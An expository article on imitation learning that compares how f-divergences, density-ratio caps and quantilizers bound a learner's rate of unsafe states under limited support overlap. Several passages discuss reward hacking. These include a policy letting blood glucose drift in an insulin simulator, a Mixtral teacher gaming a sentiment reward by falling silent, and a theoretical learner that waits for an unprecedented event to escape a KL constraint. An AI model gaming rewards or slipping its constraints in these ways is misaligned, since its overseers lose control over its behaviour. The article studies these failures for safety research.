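# Limited support overlap and the safety guarantees of distribution-matching imitation

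## Matching a demonstrator's distribution, and what overlap means

Imitation learning trains a machine to act by giving it recordings of a person or machine that already acts well. Engineers use it where competent behaviour is easy to record but nobody can write down a good numerical objective, as in driving and robotic manipulation. The recordings come from a *demonstrator* (many papers say "expert"), and the system in training is the *learner*. Distribution matching, one branch of the field, aims to give the learner the same overall pattern of behaviour as the demonstrator, including both the situations it gets into and what it does in them.

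Matching a demonstrator's distribution has an intuitive safety rationale. If the demonstrator rarely causes harm, and the learner's behaviour has nearly the same distribution, the learner should rarely cause harm either. But comparing two distributions usually means dividing one by the other, and the ratio can become extreme or undefined where one of them has little or no probability. This is often the case in dangerous situations, because competent demonstrators avoid them.

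### Policies and where they go

The usual formal setting is a Markov decision process. At each step the system is in a *state* $s$, which describes everything that bears on what happens next. The system takes an *action* $a$, and the environment moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on $s$ and $a$. A *policy* $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. One run of a policy from start to finish is an *episode*, or *trajectory*.

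Every policy has an *occupancy measure*, which records how often it visits each state-action pair. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, use the normalised form:

$$d_\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\bigl[P_0(s,a)+\gamma P_1(s,a)+\gamma^2P_2(s,a)+\cdots\bigr]$$

Here $P_t(s,a)$ is the probability that the policy is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $t$, counting from zero. In the learner's occupancy measure $d_\pi$, the discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, gives later steps less weight, and the factor $(1-\gamma)$ makes the measure sum to one. Without the discount, one could obtain the measure by running the policy forever and counting how often it visits each state. The demonstrator's occupancy measure is $d_E$. For a set $B$ of unsafe states, $d_\pi(B)$ is the learner's probability of being in one of those states, which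 a safety guarantee has to control.

A policy and its occupancy measure determine each other. Dividing $d_\pi(s,a)$ by the total for state $s$ gives back $\pi(a\mid s)$, and *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) bases its method on this correspondence. But not every distribution over state-action pairs is a possible occupancy measure, because the probability of being in a state must equal the probability of starting there plus the discounted probability of arriving there. So a learner cannot change how often it visits one state in isolation, because changing an action also changes the probabilities of the states that follow.

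### From copying actions to matching distributions

*Demonstrations* are logged state-action pairs from the demonstrator's episodes. The simplest way to use them is *behavioural cloning*, ordinary supervised learning in which the learner predicts the demonstrator's action from the state by minimising $-\mathbb{E}_{d_E}[\log\pi(a\mid s)]$. This average is over the demonstrator's states, so the objective does not account for the states the learner will reach when it acts.

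Distribution matching brings those states in. It looks for the policy that minimises a divergence between the two occupancy measures, usually one from the family of *f-divergences*:

$$D_f(d_E\,\|\,d_\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{d_\pi}\!\left[f\!\left(\frac{d_E(s,a)}{d_\pi(s,a)}\right)\right]$$

Here $f$ is a convex function with $f(1)=0$, so two identical distributions have divergence zero. Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, rewrote several well-known algorithms in this form and compared them on simulated control tasks. They concluded that most of the advantage over behavioural cloning came from matching the demonstrator's distribution over states rather than from the choice of divergence.

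The choice of divergence still makes a large difference for safety, because the divergences in this family vary widely in how they treat state-action pairs that have zero probability under one of the distributions. In the table, sums run over state-action pairs and $m = \tfrac12(d_E+d_\pi)$. The last two columns give the direct contribution to the divergence, per unit of probability, from pairs that only the demonstrator or only the imitator visits.

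| Divergence | Formula | Only the learner goes there | Only the demonstrator goes there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL (Kullback–Leibler) | $\sum d_E\log(d_E/d_\pi)$ | 0 | infinite |
| Reverse KL | $\sum d_\pi\log(d_\pi/d_E)$ | infinite | 0 |
| Jensen–Shannon | $\tfrac12\sum d_E\log(d_E/m)+\tfrac12\sum d_\pi\log(d_\pi/m)$ | $\tfrac12\log 2$ | $\tfrac12\log 2$ |
| Chi-squared | $\sum (d_\pi-d_E)^2/d_E$ | infinite | 1 |
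| Total variation | $\tfrac12\sum\lvert d_\pi-d_E\rvert$ | $\tfrac12$ | $\tfrac12$ |

Total variation therefore never exceeds 1 and Jensen–Shannon never exceeds $\log 2$, however badly the distributions disagree. The other three have no ceiling.

*Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of how the direction of KL affects which policy a learner prefers. A demonstrator avoids a tree by steering left half the time and right half the time, but the learner's policy class is too simple to do both. Under forward KL, a learner that passes safely on the left incurs a very large penalty, which is infinite if it never goes right, while one that averages the two and drives into the tree incurs a much smaller penalty. Reverse KL favors the learner that passes safely.

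GAIL (Ho and Ermon's method) minimises Jensen–Shannon divergence, AIRL minimises reverse KL, and FAIRL minimises forward KL. *Learning from Observation*, a survey by Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025), instead lists GAIL under reverse KL, but the reward it gives is the one AIRL uses.

### Support, and three ways to lack overlap

The *support* of a distribution is the set of outcomes to which it gives positive probability. *Overlap*, which statisticians also call positivity, in its minimal form requires the support of a target distribution to lie inside the support of the distribution that produced the data. For a learner judged on demonstrator data, the demonstrator's distribution must satisfy $d_E(s,a)>0$ wherever the learner's distribution has $d_\pi(s,a)>0$.

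Taken literally, this condition is often too easy to satisfy. A policy that draws its steering angle from a normal distribution gives every angle some positive density, including angles it will almost never choose. Oberst, Johansson and colleagues (2019), in *Characterization of Overlap in Observational Studies*, raise the same objection to definitions based on support alone, and set two thresholds instead. A case counts as overlapping only if each option has a probability above some $\epsilon$ there and the case lies within the smallest region containing a chosen share of the data. In practice, overlap requires probabilities that are not tiny, and someone has to choose the cutoff.

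Overlap can fail in principle. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a primer for stroke researchers, gives the example of patients who arrive more than 24 hours after a stroke, who are not eligible for clot-dissolving drugs under current guidelines. A registry whose hospitals follow this rule cannot be used to estimate what the drugs would do for such patients, however many it enrols. Automated systems produce the same gap. Tamano (2025), in *DOLCE*, observes that the policies generating logs often contain hard eligibility rules or safety constraints, and where a rule forbids an action the logs contain no information about its consequences. In both cases, any estimate of the forbidden action's effects has to rest on an assumption.

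Thin overlap is a different problem, in which the data distribution reaches the region but only rarely. Bao and Schomaker (2025), in *Feasible Dose–Response Curves for Continuous Treatments Under Positivity Violations*, study blood concentrations of an HIV drug in children. Most of their data lie between about 1 and 3.5 mg/L, and children who metabolise the drug quickly rarely reach high concentrations on standard doses. In principle, enough data would show what happens at those concentrations, but with a realistic amount, estimates depend on a few children or on extrapolation. *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds (2025)* makes the same distinction, noting that near-zero probabilities leave an effect identifiable but typically give its estimators very large variance.

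Finally, a region can have positive probability under the data distribution and still be absent from the sample. An event with probability $p$ is missing from $n$ independent episodes with probability $(1-p)^n$, so its absence depends partly on $n$. Ho and Ermon ran into this problem. In a large environment, a finite set of demonstrations leaves most of the demonstrator's estimated occupancy values at exactly zero, and a learner that matched those estimates exactly could never visit the unseen state-action pairs. This helps if the unseen pair is a crash, but if it is the swerve that avoids one, matching removes something the demonstrator would have done.

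The terminology is inconsistent. "Practical violation" means unobserved treatment levels in Bao and Schomaker's paper and near-zero probabilities in *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds*. An analyst also cannot always tell from a sample alone which problem is present. *Three Routes to One Answer (2026)* warns that in the standard overlap plots, chance sparsity or an overfitted model can look just like a structural gap. The problems still need different remedies. More episodes from the same demonstrator will eventually fill a chance gap and slowly improve thin coverage, but they will not help with a region the demonstrator cannot enter.

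### The ratio both ways up

Two density ratios run through this subject, and each is the other upside down.

The first ratio is $d_E/d_\pi$, the demonstrator's distribution divided by the learner's. *Adversarial imitation* methods, including GAIL and AIRL, use this ratio. The learner acts for a while, and a classifier learns to distinguish its state-action pairs from the demonstrator's. The algorithm then estimates the ratio from the classifier's output and converts it into a reward. AIRL uses the logarithm of the ratio, so the reward is positive for pairs the demonstrator visits more often than the learner and negative for pairs it visits less often.

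The second is $d_\pi/d_E$, learner over demonstrator. This is the *importance weight*, which makes logged data stand in for data nobody has collected. If $c(s,a)$ is the harm at a pair, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{d_\pi}[c]=\sum d_\pi\,c=\sum d_E\,\frac{d_\pi}{d_E}\,c=\mathbb{E}_{d_E}\!\left[\frac{d_\pi}{d_E}\,c\right]$$

so an analyst can average over the demonstrator's log, weighting each entry, and estimate the learner's harm without ever running the learner. This is *off-policy evaluation*. The middle step needs overlap. Wherever $d_E$ is zero the term simply drops out of the right-hand side, however much harm the learner does there. Since harm is never negative, the resulting error has a known direction: the learner looks safer than it is.

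Each ratio between the demonstrator's distribution $d_E$ and the learner's distribution $d_\pi$ diverges where its denominator goes to zero but its numerator does not. In a dangerous region that only the learner enters, $d_E/d_\pi$ is zero and $d_\pi/d_E$ has no finite value. The phrase "the density ratio is bounded" therefore means little unless the reader knows which distribution is in the numerator.

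### The same problem with patients

Statisticians have worked on this problem for decades when comparing treated and untreated patients who were not randomly assigned. The central quantity is the *propensity score*, $e(x)=\Pr(A=1\mid X=x)$, the probability that a patient with characteristics $x$ receives the treatment ($A=1$). *A tutorial for propensity score weighting methods* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains the standard correction, which weights treated patients by $1/e(x)$ and untreated patients by $1/(1-e(x))$. When scores approach 0 or 1, a few patients get extreme weights and dominate the estimate.

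The link to imitation is more than an analogy. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{p(x\mid A=1)}{p(x\mid A=0)}=\frac{e(x)}{1-e(x)}\cdot\frac{\Pr(A=0)}{\Pr(A=1)}$$

Suppose we pool equal numbers of state-action pairs visited by the learner and the demonstrator, and label the learner's pairs "treated". The propensity $e$ is then the probability that a given pair in the pool came from the learner, and the odds $e/(1-e)$ equal the density ratio $d_\pi/d_E$. Where the propensity is near 1, nearly all the visits are the learner's. Classifier-based estimates of the ratio use the same identity.

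The overlap required depends on the question. Estimating an average effect over the whole population requires both treated and untreated patients of every type. Estimating the effect on the treated requires only that each treated patient have similar untreated patients; some untreated patients may resemble nobody in the treated group. Evaluating a policy also requires overlap in only one direction. Oberst and colleagues mention the more than 471 guidelines for managing hypertension, any of which a researcher might want to test on hospital records. The researcher can test a guideline only for patients whose doctors had some chance of following it. In imitation, the demonstrator may do many things the learner never does, but problems arise when the learner does things the demonstrator never does.

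Policies do add a difficulty that a single treatment decision lacks. The occupancy ratio splits in two:

$$\frac{d_\pi(s,a)}{d_E(s,a)}=\frac{d_\pi(s)}{d_E(s)}\cdot\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_E(a\mid s)}$$

The second factor compares two rules for choosing actions, as one might compare two prescribing guidelines. The first factor has no counterpart in a one-off prescription, because a patient's characteristics precede the treatment, whereas a policy's earlier actions affect which states it reaches later.

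### Why demonstrations are thin where danger is

Some of the scarcity arises because the events themselves are rare. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, put the fatality rate for human drivers at roughly one per $10^8$ miles, so nearly all driving data contain very little about fatal crashes. They add that crashes alone would not be enough to learn from, and that a system also needs examples of near misses, where a driver got into trouble and recovered.

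A demonstrator's skill also keeps many situations out of the data. *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that an expert rarely approaches a rule boundary, so a model trained on the expert's logs has no examples of approaching one. *SAFER* (2026), another driving paper, remarks that demonstrations without mistakes also contain no corrections. On the training scenes Li and colleagues used, 8.4% of the trajectories proposed by the planner MeanFuser and 16.6% of those proposed by DiffusionDrive failed the benchmark's collision test. These trajectories are candidates that a later stage filters, and nobody drove them, so the percentages don't estimate a crash rate. They do show that planners of a kind usually trained on human driving put appreciable probability on trajectories that human drivers very rarely take.

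Some researchers generate the missing data. In *CriticalScenes*, Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026) turned ordinary recorded scenes into simulated near-collisions with evasive manoeuvres for planners to copy. After the SparseDrive planner was trained on these scenes, its collision rate fell from 52.7% to 28.2% in NeuroNCAP, a simulator built around dangerous encounters. The benefit varied between planners, but a drop that large suggests that the gap in the demonstrations caused a good part of SparseDrive's collisions.

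A more careful demonstrator has a lower $d_E(B)$, so its logs contain less information about the learner's failures. If $d_\pi(B)$ stays the same, the ratio $d_\pi/d_E$ on $B$ rises.

### A running example

Suppose an engineer has logs of 1,000 episodes from a demonstrator and wants to know how often a learner would cause harm. The demonstrator enters the unsafe set $B$ in 1 episode in 10,000, and the learner does so in 1 in 100. Counting whole episodes rather than state-action pairs keeps the arithmetic simple and gives $d_E(B)=0.0001$ and $d_\pi(B)=0.01$.

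The two otherwise behave alike, both among episodes that enter $B$ and among episodes that avoid it. The ratio $d_\pi/d_E$ therefore takes only two values, $0.01/0.0001=100$ on $B$ and $0.99/0.9999$, or about 0.99, everywhere else. The inverse ratio, $d_E/d_\pi$, is 0.01 on $B$ and about 1.01 elsewhere.

Overlap holds here in principle because the demonstrator sometimes enters $B$, but such episodes are so rare that the log may not contain one. The engineer knows none of these probabilities and has only the log and the learner's policy to work from.

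## What closeness to the demonstrator implies about unsafe states

After training, an engineer usually has some measure of how far the learner's distribution lies from the demonstrator's, but wants a limit on $d_\pi(B)$. A short derivation relates the two, and the result depends heavily on which measure the engineer chose and on the demonstrator's own rate of harm, $d_E(B)$.

### From a divergence to a bound on harm

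Sort every outcome into two bins, "in $B$" and "not in $B$", and compare only the totals. This throws away detail, and it cannot increase an f-divergence. Ke and colleagues prove the underlying lemma. For the outcomes $x$ inside $B$ and any convex $f$, it gives

$$d_\pi(B)\,f\!\left(\frac{d_E(B)}{d_\pi(B)}\right)\ \le\ \sum_{x\in B} d_\pi(x)\,f\!\left(\frac{d_E(x)}{d_\pi(x)}\right)$$

Within $B$, the ratio of total probabilities is a weighted average of the individual ratios, and a convex function of an average never exceeds the average of the function's values. Adding the matching inequality for outcomes outside $B$ shows that the full divergence is at least as large as the divergence between two coins, one landing "harm" with probability $d_E(B)$ and the other with probability $d_\pi(B)$. An engineer who knows the full divergence and $d_E(B)$ can therefore solve for the largest possible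 $d_\pi(B)$.

For total variation, the two-coin divergence is just $\lvert d_\pi(B)-d_E(B)\rvert$, so a total variation of $\delta$ gives

$$d_\pi(B)\le d_E(B)+\delta$$

For chi-squared it is $(d_\pi(B)-d_E(B))^2$ divided by $d_E(B)(1-d_E(B))$, which rearranges to

$$d_\pi(B)\le d_E(B)+\sqrt{\chi^2\, d_E(B)\,(1-d_E(B))}$$

KL has no such closed form. The engineer has to find numerically the largest $d_\pi(B)$ that satisfies

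$$d_\pi(B)\log\frac{d_\pi(B)}{d_E(B)}+(1-d_\pi(B))\log\frac{1-d_\pi(B)}{1-d_E(B)}\ \le\ \mathrm{KL}(d_\pi\|d_E)$$

A cap on the density ratio is simplest of all. If $d_\pi/d_E\le C$ everywhere, adding up over $B$ gives $d_\pi(B)\le C\,d_E(B)$.

The table applies these bounds to the running example, where the demonstrator enters $B$ in 1 episode in 10,000. The last column gives the actual value of each measure for the learner in this example, which enters $B$ in 1 episode in 100. Logarithms are natural.

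| Known about the learner | Largest $d_\pi(B)$ if $d_E(B)=0.0001$ | Largest $d_\pi(B)$ if $d_E(B)=0$ | Actual value for the example's learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| $d_\pi/d_E\le 2$ | 0.0002 | 0 | 100 |
| $\chi^2=0.01$ | 0.0011 | 0 | 0.98 |
| $\mathrm{KL}(d_\pi\|d_E)=0.01$ | 0.0038 | 0 | 0.036 |
| Total variation $=0.01$ | 0.0101 | 0.0100 | 0.0099 |
| $\mathrm{KL}(d_E\|d_\pi)=0.01$ | 0.0105 | 0.0100 | 0.0095 |
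| Jensen–Shannon $=0.01$ | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.0032 |

A learner that differs from the demonstrator only in how often it enters $B$ reaches these limits exactly, so the divergence alone cannot give tighter ones. The last column is the worrying one because the learner there causes harm a hundred times as often as the demonstrator, yet its Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.0032, out of a maximum of about 0.69. An engineer who saw that figure after training with GAIL would reasonably conclude that the learner closely matches the demonstrator.

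The measures also differ in how much their bounds tighten when the demonstrator enters unsafe states less often. Suppose $d_E(B)$ falls a hundredfold, to one in a million. The total variation bound stays at about 0.01, the bound from $\mathrm{KL}(d_\pi\|d_E)$ falls from 0.0038 to 0.0016, and the chi-squared bound falls from 0.0011 to 0.0001. Only the bound from the ratio cap also falls a hundredfold.

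Chi-squared has the further advantage of covering harm that comes in degrees. For any cost $c(s,a)$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\bigl\lvert\mathbb{E}_{d_\pi}[c]-\mathbb{E}_{d_E}[c]\bigr\rvert\le\sqrt{\chi^2\,\mathrm{Var}_{d_E}(c)}$$

and a cost of 1 inside $B$ and 0 outside returns the earlier bound. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derive a related result for *reward hacking*, where a system scores well on a flawed objective and badly on the one its designers had in mind. A trusted base policy takes the demonstrator's role. If the flawed and true rewards have correlation $r$ on the state-action pairs the base policy visits, then

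$$\frac{\text{gain in true reward}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}}\ \ge\ \frac1r\left(\frac{\text{gain in flawed reward}}{\sigma_{\text{flawed}}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

where both gains are relative to the base policy and each $\sigma$ is a standard deviation under it. The theorem requires the base policy's support to contain the learner's.

Laidlaw and colleagues then trained policies on flawed rewards, with penalties for departing from the base policy. In a simulator of insulin dosing, a policy could give slightly smaller doses at each step and stay close to the base policy's actions, yet let blood glucose move far outside the healthy range. The base policy's true score was −72.6 thousand, and training without a penalty gave −599 thousand. Penalising the KL divergence between actions gave −73.4 thousand, no better than the base policy. Penalising the divergence between occupancy measures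 gave −48.9 thousand with KL and −47.6 thousand with chi-squared, so nearly all the benefit in that task came from comparing occupancy measures. In a small gridworld the choice of divergence mattered more, with scores of 9.17 for chi-squared and 6.86 for KL.

Each of these divergences has to be estimated. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), a follow-up, estimates the chi-squared divergence from a trained classifier or, where states and actions are discrete, from visit counts. An error in that estimate carries over into the bound.

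### States the demonstrator never enters

When $d_E(B)=0$, the direction of the divergence determines whether a finite divergence guarantees that the policy avoids $B$. In the f-divergence formula, the ratio $d_E/d_\pi$ is zero on $B$, so each visit to $B$ contributes $f(0)$. If $f(0)$ is infinite, as it is for $\mathrm{KL}(d_\pi\|d_E)$ and chi-squared, any finite divergence forces $d_\pi(B)=0$.

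For KL the other way round, $f(0)$ is zero. All that remains of the two-coin divergence is $\log\frac{1}{1-d_\pi(B)}$, and a value of $K$ permits

$$d_\pi(B)\le 1-e^{-K}$$

If the KL divergence from the demonstrator's distribution over whole episodes to the policy's is $K$ nats (the unit of KL under natural logarithms), the policy may enter a region the demonstrator never enters in up to 1% of episodes for $K=0.01$, 9.5% for $K=0.1$ and 63% for $K=1$. Behavioural cloning minimises this divergence, so $K$ measures how far a cloned policy falls short of a perfect fit. Matching under the Jensen–Shannon divergence also allows some probability of entering such regions, because its $f(0)$ is finite.

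Researchers call $\mathrm{KL}(d_E\|d_\pi)$ *mode-covering* and $\mathrm{KL}(d_\pi\|d_E)$ *mode-seeking*. A mode is a cluster of common behaviour, such as passing the tree on the left in the earlier example. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *f-GAIL*, explain that the two differ because $\mathrm{KL}(d_E\|d_\pi)$ weights each discrepancy by the demonstrator's probability and $\mathrm{KL}(d_\pi\|d_E)$ weights it by the learner's. Their method learns $f$ during training. It reached 80–95% of the expert's score on a simulated walking task, where two fixed divergences reached 30–70%. But training then also sets the size of $f(0)$, which determines how the method treats never-visited states.

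Ke and colleagues argue that the mode-seeking direction is safer because even a learner that fails by always turning left follows a path the demonstrator has taken. They checked this on a three-by-three grid with an undesirable centre square, listing every policy in the learner's class and computing its divergence exactly. The best policy under $\mathrm{KL}(d_\pi\|d_E)$ kept to one of the demonstrator's routes, while the best ones under the opposite direction and under Jensen–Shannon interpolated between routes. In a second test, with three actions, the preference for a single mode disappeared when the control noise was high.

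The argument has a large gap, which they acknowledge. No finite sample can establish a distribution's support without further assumptions, so the only upper bound on $\mathrm{KL}(d_\pi\|d_E)$ that the data can justify is infinity. Their algorithm computes and minimises a *lower* bound on the divergence, but a guarantee about harm needs an upper bound.

They suggest adding random noise to both distributions, which makes the ratio finite. But the noisy demonstrator then enters $B$ with positive probability, so the guarantee of exclusion becomes one of the ordinary bounds in the table. They also suggest directly penalising anything the demonstrator is known to avoid, such as hitting obstacles, but this covers only the hazards somebody has listed. The standard set-up for both directions of KL also has a practical problem. In *Reparameterized Variational Divergence Minimization for Stable Imitation*,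 Arumugam, Dey and colleagues (2020) found that it crashed from exploding gradients in every environment they tried.

### Finite logs and long episodes

So far we have assumed that the engineer knows $d_E(B)$. In practice the engineer has a log, which probably contains no visits to $B$. In the running example, 1,000 demonstrator episodes contain none about 90% of the time. By a standard rule, if $n$ independent episodes contain no visit, the 95% upper confidence bound $p$ on the probability of a visit per episode satisfies $(1-p)^n=0.05$, so $p\approx 3/n$. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this rule, for $n$ above 30, to surgeons reading reports of operations with no complications.

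For 1,000 clean episodes, the rule gives 0.003, thirty times the demonstrator's true rate of 0.0001. With 0.003 in place of the true rate, the bounds become 0.006 for a ratio cap of 2, 0.0085 for a chi-squared of 0.01, 0.013 for a total variation of 0.01, and 0.0136 for a $\mathrm{KL}(d_\pi\|d_E)$ of 0.01. The KL bound is no longer tighter than the total variation bound, because that advantage depended on knowing that the demonstrator was very safe. To support a figure of 0.0001, the engineer would need about 30,000 clean episodes.

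Time adds another factor. An occupancy measure averages over steps, but people usually care whether an episode goes wrong at any point. The chance of ever entering $B$ is at most the sum of the chances at each step, so in an episode of $T$ steps

$$\Pr(\text{ever enter }B)\le T\,d_\pi(B)$$

where $d_\pi$ averages equally over the steps. With discounting, $1/(1-\gamma)$ takes the place of $T$, and the bound covers an episode that ends with probability $1-\gamma$ after each step. Over 100 steps, a per-step bound of 0.0002 becomes 0.02. A per-step bound of 0.0101 becomes 1.01, which says nothing.

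The multiplication can be too pessimistic because it counts every step of a long stay in $B$ separately. Suppose two learners each spend 1% of their time in $B$ over episodes of 100 steps. The first spends one entire episode out of every hundred in $B$, so harm occurs in 1% of its episodes. The second enters $B$ for one step in every episode, so harm occurs in all of them.

Ke and colleagues prove more generally that the divergence between two policies' distributions over whole episodes is at least as large as the divergence between their average occupancy measures. They would prefer to match whole episodes, but the number of possible episodes grows exponentially with length, so they match the averages instead.

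### Quantilizers and capped ratios

A ratio cap gives the strongest bound, so one could build a system that satisfies a cap by design. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes such a design by MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor, called a *quantilizer*. It takes a base distribution $D$ over actions, such as those a human might take, ranks the actions by a utility function, and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$, so a 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top tenth.

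A $q$-quantilizer makes no action more than $1/q$ times as likely as it is under $D$, so $C=1/q$. For any nonnegative cost, a 0.1-quantilizer's expected cost is at most 10 times the base distribution's, and a 0.01-quantilizer's is at most 100 times. If $D$ is the running example's demonstrator choosing among whole episodes, a 0.1-quantilizer enters $B$ at most once in 1,000 episodes. It reaches that rate only if every episode that enters $B$ ranks in the top tenth.

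Taylor also proved that no other strategy offers a better guarantee for the same expected utility. If a strategy makes some action much more likely than $D$ does, an adversary could place the hidden cost entirely on that action, as *When to use quantilization* explains. If the strategy takes an action with $D(a)=0$, the possible loss has no limit, because the demonstrations provide no information about that action's cost.

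The guarantee requires the hidden part of the objective to be a cost with limited upside. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that the guarantee fails if demonstrators can also produce unlimited hidden benefits. Their average may then look acceptable because large benefits offset large harms, but a quantilizer might keep the harms and drop the benefits. This problem does not arise for the probability of entering $B$, which is never negative.

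Carey's experiments are less encouraging than the theory. In three simulated games with misleading scores, quantilizers trained on human play beat systems that maximised the score, but they did not consistently beat plain imitation. A 0.01-quantilizer did substantially better than imitation in a hopping task, while quantilizers did somewhat worse in a driving task and in video pinball. Pinball was the only one of the three games where the guarantee applied. Carey points out that the quantilizers could only approximate the top fraction of the base distribution because they were trained on samples from it. In pinball, the top quarter was 95 of 380 recorded games.

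Repetition also weakens the cap. If a system quantilizes each decision separately, the ratio can grow by a factor of $C$ each time, so ten decisions at $C=10$ permit a factor of ten billion over the whole sequence. MIRI's announcement lists repeated games among the settings where ordinary quantilizers behave poorly. Carey avoids the problem by ranking whole episodes, and *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to Markov decision processes with a polynomial-time algorithm.

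Someone still has to choose $C$. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, set it from data. They start with a safe policy $\pi_0$ and an optimised policy $\pi_t$, and act with probability proportional to

$$\min\bigl(\pi_t(a\mid x),\ \beta\,\pi_0(a\mid x)\bigr)$$

where $x$ is the situation. A small $\beta$ reproduces the safe policy and a large one the optimised policy. The procedure raises $\beta$ in steps. At each step it reweights the harms in the safe policy's log, adds an allowance for one unseen case with the worst possible outcome, and stops before the total exceeds a tolerance $\alpha$. On a synthetic problem modelled on the design of biological molecules, over 80% of the unconstrained policy's proposals became infeasible, while the capped policy's rate followed the chosen tolerance.

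Those tolerances were generous, however, at 0.2 in one experiment and above 0.6 in the most successful runs of another. When harms are rare, the allowance for the unseen case limits what the procedure can certify. With 1,000 harmless records of equal weight, this allowance alone contributes 1/1,001, so the procedure could not certify a harm rate below about 0.001, ten times the rate of the running example's demonstrator.

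### Closeness to a learned imitator

Often nobody can compute the demonstrator's probabilities, so engineers keep the learner close to a model of the demonstrator instead. Developers of language models commonly train a base model to predict human text, then improve it by reinforcement learning with a penalty on $\mathrm{KL}(\text{learner}\|\text{base model})$. This direction of the KL divergence excludes what the base model would never do.

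Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this protection can fail. KL does not obey the triangle inequality, so a learner can be close to a base model that is close to the demonstrator and still be far from the demonstrator. Suppose the demonstrator never takes a certain action, and the base model gives it probability 0.001 but otherwise matches the demonstrator. Then $\mathrm{KL}(\text{demonstrator}\|\text{base})$ is about 0.001. If the learner is identical to the base model, $\mathrm{KL}(\text{learner}\|\text{base})$ is zero but $\mathrm{KL}(\text{learner}\|\text{demonstrator})$ is infinite. Training a predictor typically controls only $\mathrm{KL}(\text{demonstrator}\|\text{base})$, which does not constrain the base model's behavior in states the demonstrator never enters.

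A learner that is also optimising can then amplify the base model's small errors. Setting $d_\pi(B)=1$ in the two-coin KL shows that, with a budget of $K$ nats per episode, a learner can do with certainty anything the base model does with probability at least $e^{-K}$. This threshold is about 1 in 22,000 for 10 nats and about 1 in 485 million for 20 nats.

Their main theorem is that such openings always exist for an idealised Bayesian imitator, one that considers every computable hypothesis about the demonstrator and favours short programs. For each hypothesis there is another that makes the same predictions until some event $E$ first occurs, and afterwards predicts whatever maximises reward. No data from before $E$ can distinguish the two, so the second hypothesis's weight relative to the first depends only on how many extra bits its program needs, mostly to describe $E$ and the reward.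 If $E$ is simple, the extra length is small, and a learner that waits for $E$ and then maximises reward stays within a modest KL budget, however the demonstrator would have behaved. More data helps very little, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. The complexity of the simplest one still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

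To look for the effect in a real model, Cohen and colleagues had Mixtral-8x7B play a teacher talking to a student, and rewarded the teacher for positive sentiment in the student's replies. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. When the teacher was allowed to diverge from the original model by 20 nats over a 256-token conversation, much of that divergence came early, as it switched to silence. Staying silent then added almost nothing. With a 10-nat limit, the teacher made the switch only partly. GPT-3.5-turbo, acting as judge, preferred the original model's teaching to the 20-nat version's in 89% of comparisons. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 human conversations contains a teacher who repeatedly says nothing, so the teacher kept within 10 nats of the model had probably moved more than 10 nats from human behaviour.

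That supports part of the argument, because it shows optimisation steering a predictive model into a simple pattern that people rarely produce, with little KL divergence. But the evidence is seven training runs in one environment, with one run discarded for learning too little, and the teacher did not wait for an unprecedented event. The theorem would also need silence to be simple because it earned reward, and Cohen and colleagues concede that this was not why it was simple. They also concede that the idealised imitator is not a realistic machine-learning system.

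The 2024 paper proposes using the imitator from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, which keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These probabilities add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator what to do. If the true demonstrator is in the set, the imitator never overestimates an action's probability, so a KL limit relative to the imitator is at least as strict as the same limit relative to the demonstrator. In a toy task with about half a million candidate models, the imitator asked for help roughly 490 times in 32,768 steps and avoided every bad outcome. Nobody knows how to compute this imitator for models of realistic size. An ensemble of ordinary models might approximate it, but the 2024 paper hesitates to recommend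 one where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the relevant hypotheses.

Two other proposals partly answer the objection, though neither was written as a reply. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest replacing KL with chi-squared. Under a chi-squared budget of $X$, a policy can make a behaviour certain only if the base model gives it a probability of at least $1/(1+X)$. For a budget of 10, that minimum is 1 in 11, compared with 1 in 22,000 under KL. This makes it harder to amplify the base model's errors, but the policy can still take an action the demonstrator never would if the base model gives that action some probability. The calibration method of Prinster and colleagues makes it possible to measure the base model's own record of harm instead of relying on its resemblance to a human. Their guarantee assumes that new situations come from the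 same distribution as the logged ones, an assumption that fails for an unprecedented event.

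## Estimating density ratios with a classifier

The bounds in the previous section require a ratio or a divergence that engineers can seldom calculate. They usually have only samples, which consist of the demonstrator's recorded state-action pairs and as many of the learner's pairs as they choose to generate. Adversarial imitation uses a classifier, the *discriminator*, to estimate the ratio from these samples. The estimate can be good where both sets contain data, but where only one does, the samples barely constrain it, and the result depends on how engineers designed and trained the network.

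### The training loop

Ho and Ermon built GAIL as a loop, and its relatives differ mainly in the fourth step:

1. Run the current learner and record the state-action pairs it visits.
2. Update the discriminator $D(s,a)$, which estimates the probability that a pair came from the demonstrator.
3. Convert its output into a ratio, $D/(1-D)$.
4. Turn the ratio into a reward for each pair the learner visited.
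5. Update the policy by reinforcement learning to collect more reward, and start again.

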